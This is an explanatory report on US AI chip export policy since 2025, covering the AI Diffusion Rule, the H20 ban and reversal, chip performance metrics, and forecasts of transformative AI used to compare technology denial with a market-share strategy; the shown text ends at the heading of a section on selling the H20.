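# Technology denial and market share in US AI export policy since 2025

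## The two strategies and why the date of transformative AI matters

American companies design most of the chips on which the world trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI), and the US government decides which foreign buyers may buy them. Since January 2025 its policy has moved between two strategies. *Technology denial* aims to keep the US ahead of China in AI by refusing China the chips, computing services or chipmaking tools it needs. The *market-share strategy* means selling American chips and AI systems widely, so that foreign developers and governments depend on them and Chinese suppliers lose customers.

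The Trump administration has acted on both strategies, sometimes within months of each other. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that it had inherited. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed that decision and later licensed the more powerful H200. It has also promoted exports of complete American AI systems to other countries. A rule on offshore computing followed in November 2026, and members of Congress have attached chip bills to the 2027 defence act.

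Which strategy serves the United States better depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the military balance as much as the industrial revolution did.

### The chips and the licences

An AI accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, the arithmetic on which AI models run. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading seller. Developers need them both to train models and to run them. Training uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months to set a model's internal parameters from data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A country short of accelerators can train fewer large models, serve fewer users with the models it has, and run fewer automated agents on them.

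Exporters of controlled chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS may review applications under a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant shows good reason, or case by case, judging each sale on its facts with no default. It can open or close a market by switching between these standards, without changing the list of controlled chips.

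To decide which chips belong on that list, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip performs fewer operations a second on longer numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts short and long operations on one scale. Nvidia's H100, which was widely used for large training runs in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's. TPP measures only arithmetic, not how fast a chip moves data to and from its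 memory. Memory speed matters a great deal in inference, so a chip with a low TPP can run models better than one would expect from its TPP alone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. It gave a mainly military reason, writing that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The early controls were based on a chip's computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, and companies made special versions for Chinese buyers, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary by a think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics. In October 2023 BIS simplified the test to rely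 mainly on computing performance and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It set a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for the remaining destinations, except for companies with headquarters or a parent company in an embargoed country. A second rule, published at the same time, revised the controls on chipmaking equipment.

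### What each strategy would do with the same chip

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to buy an H100, and an official who follows technology denial refuses the sale. The benefit is that the developer can do less computing, which means a smaller training run or fewer copies of a model in service. The drawbacks are the lost revenue and whatever the developer does instead, which may be to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, or to learn to do more with less computing.

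An official who follows the market-share strategy approves the sale, accepting that China will have one more H100. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. The developer keeps writing software for American hardware, which makes it harder to switch later, and Huawei loses the revenue and experience it would have gained from the order.

Both strategies depend on assumptions about how China will behave. Denial works only as long as Chinese companies cannot replace what the United States withholds. The International Center for Law & Economics cites two signs that they adapt quickly. DeepSeek released a competitive, though not leading, reasoning model that reportedly needed far less computing than American companies typically use, and Huawei has sold phones with processors made in China on a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process. Neither example shows that China can make accelerators in the quantities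 that large-scale AI needs. The market-share strategy works only if Chinese customers stay with American suppliers once they have a choice, and if the Chinese government lets them.

The worry about losing customers predates the current administration. After the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep the controls as focused as it could.

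### Chips for China, chips for third countries, and chipmaking equipment

Arguments about "chip exports" often run together decisions on which the two strategies give very different advice.

The strategies of technology denial and market share conflict over the sale of AI chips to China. A sale that keeps a Chinese developer on American hardware also gives it computing power, and no licence condition can fully separate the two effects. Officials can seek a compromise by allowing sales of chips less powerful than the best, but a chip too weak to help Chinese AI is probably also too weak to keep Chinese customers, so selling weaker chips reduces the benefit along with the risk.

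The disagreement over sales to third countries is narrower, because supporters of both strategies would sell to them and differ over how many conditions to attach. Supporters of denial do not object to a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia as such, but they worry about leakage to China. This can happen through diversion, in which exported chips are moved to a buyer or country that was not authorised to receive them. It can also happen through remote access, in which chips in a data centre abroad are used over a network without being imported. Guarding against leakage takes licences, caps or inspections, which slow sales and irritate the governments whose custom the market-share strategy is meant to win. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers that already hope to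 depend less on both Washington and Beijing. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal also warns that foreign partners will adopt American AI technology more slowly if they come to mistrust it.

Chipmaking equipment raises a separate issue because a machine in a Chinese factory produces chips for years. A denial strategy blocks sales of these machines to limit China's computing power. A consistent market-share strategy also gives reason to block them, since they help build up the Chinese suppliers whose customers the strategy is meant to win. The companies that sell the machines disagree, but the International Center for Law & Economics reports that the "death spiral" they warned of early on did not happen and that the first two years of controls were very good for their business.

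Equipment controls have their own practical problems. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate because it does not control the whole trade. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, made 29% of its 2023 sales to customers in China. Controls also need to take effect quickly. When companies complained about the short notice in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

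The two strategies look less opposed than the debate suggests once these decisions are separated. A government can refuse advanced chips and equipment to China and allow sales to nearly everyone else. Supporters of denial would then get most of what they want, and supporters of market share would give up only one country, though a very large one. The October 2023 rule already worked roughly this way, with a presumption of denial for China and of approval for most other destinations. The two sides still disagree about how much the Chinese market matters, and in particular whether Huawei, with that market to itself, would grow strong enough to compete for customers elsewhere.

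### When forecasters expect it

Forecasters all use milestones that are easier to recognise instead of applying the industrial-revolution test as it stands. Their dates differ partly because they choose different milestones.

The group with the earliest dates is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and forecasts the automation of AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November the group turned to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They place Top-Expert-Dominating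 AI after that, defined as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires a single system that meets a list of criteria, not a bundle of specialised parts, and accepts either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than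 five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
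| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely) | Experts: median 2050, 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047 |

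These forecasts have changed quickly. In late July the Metaculus dates were August 2028 and October 2032, and within three months one moved about a year earlier and the other about two. In August the AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish author, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November all the authors expected one in 2027.

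The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, looked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Human researchers still controlled the work. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly,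 There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

For export policy, the early dates need to be moved later for two reasons. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but companies and governments are now openly discussing doing so. Also, an automated researcher inside one laboratory would not immediately change the economy or the military balance, though its makers may do so soon afterwards.

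The most distant forecasts should be moved earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes systems that are too expensive or that their developers keep to themselves, but such systems could matter a great deal to an army. The experts who put AGI at 2050 also gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least as large an effect on society as electricity, which is close to what "transformative" means here. These experts have also tended to underestimate progress. Their median forecast for the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

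Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a short test, and it provides little evidence about whether progress will run into obstacles later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of forecasters and considers none especially reliable. Given the evidence of autumn 2026, officials have reason to give the next few years more weight than they would have in the spring, but not to plan for those years alone.

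### Why the date changes the choice

Denial brings benefits early and its drawbacks build up later, while a market-share strategy carries its risk at the start and any benefits come over many years. The International Center for Law & Economics distinguishes between transformative AI arriving in two or three years, when controls could keep China from using advanced AI at scale, and arriving after a decade or more, by which time China will probably make its own chips.

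The effects of blocking or approving the sale of even one H100 depend on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose Washington blocks a sale to a Chinese developer in 2026. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the developer lacks the chip when it matters most, and Huawei has had two years to profit from the refusal. If it arrives in 2040, the chip would have been scrapped long before, but the Chinese chip industry has had fourteen more years of protected customers. Now suppose Washington approves the sale. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the chip is in use in China at the worst moment, and two years of extra revenue do little to make up for that. If it arrives in 2040, the chip no longer matters, and the developer may have spent fourteen years building on American technology.

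Much of the argument depends on that "may" and on the assumption that controls drive Chinese chipmaking forward. If Beijing would fund a domestic industry whatever Washington did, then denial has smaller long-run drawbacks than the example suggests, and pursuing market share brings less benefit.

Since the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown, a strategy should be *robust*, meaning that its results stay acceptable across the plausible dates. A strategy that is the best available for 2030 can fail this test because it does badly in 2028 or in 2045. Zvi applies the same idea to plans for AI in general. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it counts on arrival in 2027 and has no fallback for a longer wait. For export policy, an acceptable result if transformative AI comes early is that the United States is still ahead of China in computing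 power. If it comes late, American companies should still have customers abroad and a technical lead that makes their products worth buying.

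## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last full week in office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended American control over AI chips to the whole world. Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule also governed where anyone, including American companies, could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the rule possibly the most ambitious technological statecraft in modern history.

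BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, but it left the text in the regulations until 19 November 2026. The rule combined technology denial with an attempt to steer the spread of American computing. Critics mainly objected that limits on sales push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, an objection that also applies to any later limit on sales to third countries.

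### Who could buy chips, and how many

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip to any country, unless an exception applied. The requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that had high computing power for their area. It covered the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, but not the H20. How an export was treated depended on where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters.

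Buyers had nearly free access to the chips in 18 allied countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company headquartered in this group needed no licence, but it had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or rent them out to such companies for training the most advanced models.

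The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The presumption also applied to their companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese cloud company could not avoid it by ordering chips for a data centre in another country.

That left about 120 countries, by Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would presume approval for each of them until the chips it had licensed there reached a total of 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s it comes to:

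790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

The cap measured total computing power rather than the number of chips, so newer, more powerful chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have bought about 22,000 of them under the default cap. India and Iceland had the same default cap. The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did not count chips exported before 2025 and let BIS raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government gave the United States security assurances.

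Small orders did not need a licence. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, and these chips did not count against its country's cap. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a large buyer could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. A separate exception let private factories outside the embargoed countries receive chips to build into servers, so the rule would not interrupt supply chains.

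### Approved data centres

Companies that wanted to build large data centres in the capped countries could apply for one of two kinds of validated end user status, under which BIS approved the company once instead of reviewing each shipment.

A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a *universal* validated end user, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in those 19 countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half its total in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could place up to 250,000 outside the 19 countries, with no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia, for example.

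A *national* validated end user could come from any country not under embargo, but needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its allowance in each country started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose every quarter to 5,064 million in 2027.

Chips that went to either kind of company did not count against the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s, but only if companies vetted by BIS held the extra chips. Those companies had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, staff and supply chains.

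| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

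### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted exports of trained models, which no earlier American chip control had done. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It would presume denial for recipients from outside the United States and the allied group. Companies from the group needed no licence, but they had to store the weights securely in any country outside it. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on American chips.

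BIS was stricter with model weights than with chips because a thief has to copy a set of weights only once and can then send it anywhere, whereas a smuggler has to move thousands of chips to build a large cluster. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already in use around the world, and it expected the next generation to make dangerous activities, such as developing weapons, significantly easier.

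Open-weight models were exempt, and at the time BIS knew of none trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved. If the best open model was as capable as a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less compute than that would need no licence, because there would be no reason to steal a model worse than one available for download. A strong open model from China would therefore have loosened the American control. Foreign customers could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, because the rule restricted only where the weights were stored.

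### How the rule combined the two strategies

The Diffusion Rule denied China AI chips and model weights, and much of the rest of it was meant to stop China from getting them through other countries. But BIS also accepted two of the arguments for selling widely. It wrote that the world could not gain the full benefits of AI unless vetted foreign organisations could obtain large numbers of chips or advanced models. It added that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to stay in the lead.

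The rule therefore tried to control how American computing spread. Middle-tier governments could get more chips by promising better security, and their companies could get more by becoming validated end users. American cloud companies could serve these countries on a large scale if they kept most of their chips in the United States and allied countries. Heim of RAND, a US research institute, asked in the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. An ordinary market-share strategy would create one by selling as much as possible, whereas the Diffusion Rule relied on foreign buyers wanting American chips enough to accept conditions.

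The rule also depended on a view of how fast AI would develop. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year", and that by 2030 they planned clusters many times larger than any existing ones. The bureau set the allowances of national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

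If the allowance trailed the leading clusters by a year, BIS estimated that a leading cluster would have about 120,000 H100s in early 2025, the allowance for early 2026, and about 320,000 in early 2026, the allowance for 2027. The default country cap did not grow, so by those estimates it would have fallen from about two-fifths of a leading cluster to less than a sixth over that year.

A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could still have trained a model large enough to fall under the weight control. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS intended the caps to allow any model short of the frontier, and wanted time to understand the risks of each generation before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread.

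The rule gave no date for transformative AI, and BIS justified it by pointing to weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. Some of the thinking around it was about larger changes that might come soon. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, described a strategy of keeping the most advanced AI under the physical control of the United States and trusted partners. It found the clearest statement of the reasons in a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that breakthroughs could greatly affect the balance of power within a few years. Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems, which he thought would fit the term AGI, would probably arrive during Trump's presidency.

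A one-generation lead matters most if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but the capped countries' resentment could last much longer. BIS left itself room to adjust by setting caps only through 2027 and planning to review later caps every year.

### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it misguided and complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. He argued that it would put bureaucrats in charge of how American companies designed and sold their products, and that it covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The last point was weak, because the rule let chips not designed or marketed for data centres go to any country not under embargo without a licence. The complaint about bureaucracy was stronger, because a seller had to track its customers'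 parent companies, each country's running total and each buyer's own allowance, and the rule applied even to countries where nobody suspected diversion.

Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centres, objected to the rule before it was published. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, warned that the rule would give most of the world market for AI chips to Chinese competitors. Oracle also had its own reason to dislike the location limits, which favoured the largest cloud companies. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in one middle-tier country, while one with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there.

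The defenders' best answer to Oracle's warning was that China had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, later gave evidence for this. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Because each Ascend is less powerful than an H100, even exporting all of them would have supplied less computing power than the default caps allowed four countries combined. The defenders' answer depends on Chinese production staying small, but only through the end of 2027, when the caps would have ended.

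The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* makes a stronger version of the objection. It accepts that China will need time to match American computing power, but argues that Chinese companies are competing in other ways, with cheaper and more efficient AI, open models and unrestricted cloud services. These appeal to countries frustrated by American policy, and the companies will be hard to dislodge once they are established. A country can adopt Chinese AI without Huawei's chips by running a Chinese open model on the American chips that the small-order exception allows.

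DeepSeek released such a model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the release as a feat of engineering that dramatically lowered the barrier to the spread of AI. The release also exposed a weakness in BIS's use of training operations to measure capability. By a standard estimate, the base model behind R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the rule's threshold. BIS had acknowledged that better measures might appear. Defenders of the rule could reply that the number of chips remained important, because a developer with DeepSeek's methods and more chips would do even better. That is true of the race to build the best model, but it applies much less to a government that wants a cheap model that is good enough.

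Governments in the middle tier objected to their rank as well as to the size of the cap. The rule split the European Union, placing ten members among the allies and leaving the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, under the cap. The European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on some members and argued that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy chips without limits. Poland, a NATO ally and a large buyer of American weapons, also protested. A government could double its cap by giving assurances, and approved companies could build beyond it, but a close ally would still have to ask Washington for something that Germany received automatically.

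The Trump administration repeated both the commercial and the diplomatic complaints. In May 2025 BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It kept the policy of denying AI technology to China, and promised to share the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

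The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that supports strong controls on China, had taken a more favourable view two weeks earlier. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and argued that "despite its risks" the rule could help preserve the American lead, because the coming years would be critical.

The caps never applied, so there are no results that could settle the dispute. The rule's defenders were probably right that few buyers could have switched to Chinese chips before 2028, and its critics were probably right that it reduced goodwill toward the United States in countries such as Poland and Portugal, where the risk of diversion was low. BIS could have met much of that criticism by adding such countries to the allied group and keeping conditions for places where diversion was more likely.

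### Eighteen months without a replacement

The rule took legal effect on the day of its release, but BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, which left the next administration to decide whether to keep it. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements, said it would formalize the rescission in a Federal Register notice, and promised a replacement.

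The notice took 18 months, and in the meantime the text of the Diffusion Rule apparently stayed in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026 by amending a paragraph on licence reviews that came from the Diffusion Rule. Exporters had to rely on an announcement that officials would not enforce the rule.

In practice BIS went back to the system of October 2023. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that just before the replacement, exporters needed licences to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere that had their headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. Other buyers in Poland or Malaysia needed no licence and faced no cap. Exports to the Gulf states needed licences, and the administration negotiated with those states directly.

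BIS also issued three pieces of guidance on the day it dropped the rule. One concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, which BIS said had probably been designed or made with American technology and without the required licence. US law forbids anyone to deal in an item they know is the product of a violation, so a company that bought or used an Ascend chip risked American penalties, even outside the United States. BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world broke US export controls, then softened the wording to a warning about the risk. China's commerce ministry condemned the guidance and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry it out.

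The second document warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a customer would use American chips to train AI models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. The third listed signs of diversion, to help companies check their buyers.

The Ascend guidance addressed the same worry that critics had raised about the caps, but it did so by making Chinese chips riskier to use rather than making American chips easier to buy. This could protect Nvidia's market in third countries without another sale. Its deterrent effect depended on whether a foreign buyer had American business to lose. It could do little to deter buyers inside China, where the state was promoting Huawei's chips.

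None of this replaced the Diffusion Rule's system for approving large data centres abroad, or its limits on renting out chips to train advanced models. BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service did not count as an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore still seek access to chips in other countries' data centres.

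BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in its new rule on offshore computing, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It did not mention the rescission in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. The split may help explain the delay.

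Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's capped tier. The administration thus now shared its predecessor's concern about leakage through third countries, though it applied the new licence requirement to five of them rather than about 120.

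## The H20 chip: ban, reversal and a 15% revenue share

In early 2025, Chinese companies could still order Nvidia's H20 chip without an American licence because neither the Diffusion Rule nor earlier controls covered it. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August it granted licences, and officials said they expected 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the licences, far less than the $8 billion it had expected the ban to cost it in a single quarter.

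### A chip made to fit the 2023 limits

The October 2023 rule tested chips for the Chinese market on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops a manufacturer from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones. According to *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), an engineering reference page, the rule's lower thresholds caught a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

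The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Nvidia makes it from the same piece of silicon as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres. Its scores are therefore:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was too low to meet the second condition. Nvidia reached these numbers partly by switching off processing cores. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* cites a benchmark entry showing that the H20 has 78 working blocks of cores, compared with 132 in the fastest H100.

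The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100. The table's H20 figures come from Wccftech, and its H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
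| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second |

In training, a chip processes thousands of pieces of text together and uses each number it reads from memory in many operations, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train. Training on H20s is possible but expensive, because a developer would need almost seven of them to match the arithmetic of one H100 and would use nearly four times as much electricity. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at between 3.3 and 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work.

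Inference makes different demands. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, which fills 70 GB. If the chip answers one user, its memory sets this ceiling:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

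H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

The H20 comes out about 19% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. Before the H20 went into mass production, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would beat the H100 by over 20% on this measure.

This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once for a whole group of requests, so computing speed matters more as the group grows. Each token in the example takes about 140 billion operations. At around 40 simultaneous requests, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed and the H100 overtakes it. The H100 does not reach its own limit until about 300. Long documents restore some of the H20's advantage, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's text. A company with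 H20s can therefore run good models well, but it will serve fewer users per chip than a competitor with H100s if both run their chips at full capacity.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

Chinese demand for the H20 was growing when the US government intervened. Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had been ordering more of the chips because of strong demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models.

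On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters or a parent there. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connecting to other chips, or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered these features. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to the MI308, a chip made by Nvidia's American rival AMD.

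The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. American rules count a machine as a supercomputer if it can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second in a limited space. The H20 performs 44 trillion a second, so about 4,500 of them would be enough, and a large AI cluster can easily have that many. The chip is still poor at scientific computing, which requires 64-bit arithmetic. On that, it is 34 to 67 times slower than the H100, according to Tom's Hardware.

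TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, possibly in violation of American rules. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story reprinted by Fidelity, quoted a group that thought the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was probably in breach as well. These were allegations, but they weaken the idea that the H20 was useful only for inference.

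Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and for components it had promised to buy. The loss was large because Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China. The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion, according to the quarterly results that Nvidia (2025) published in May. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived, but could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the next quarter. By the company's estimates, the ban stopped more than $10 billion of sales in less than four months.

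### The case for selling the H20

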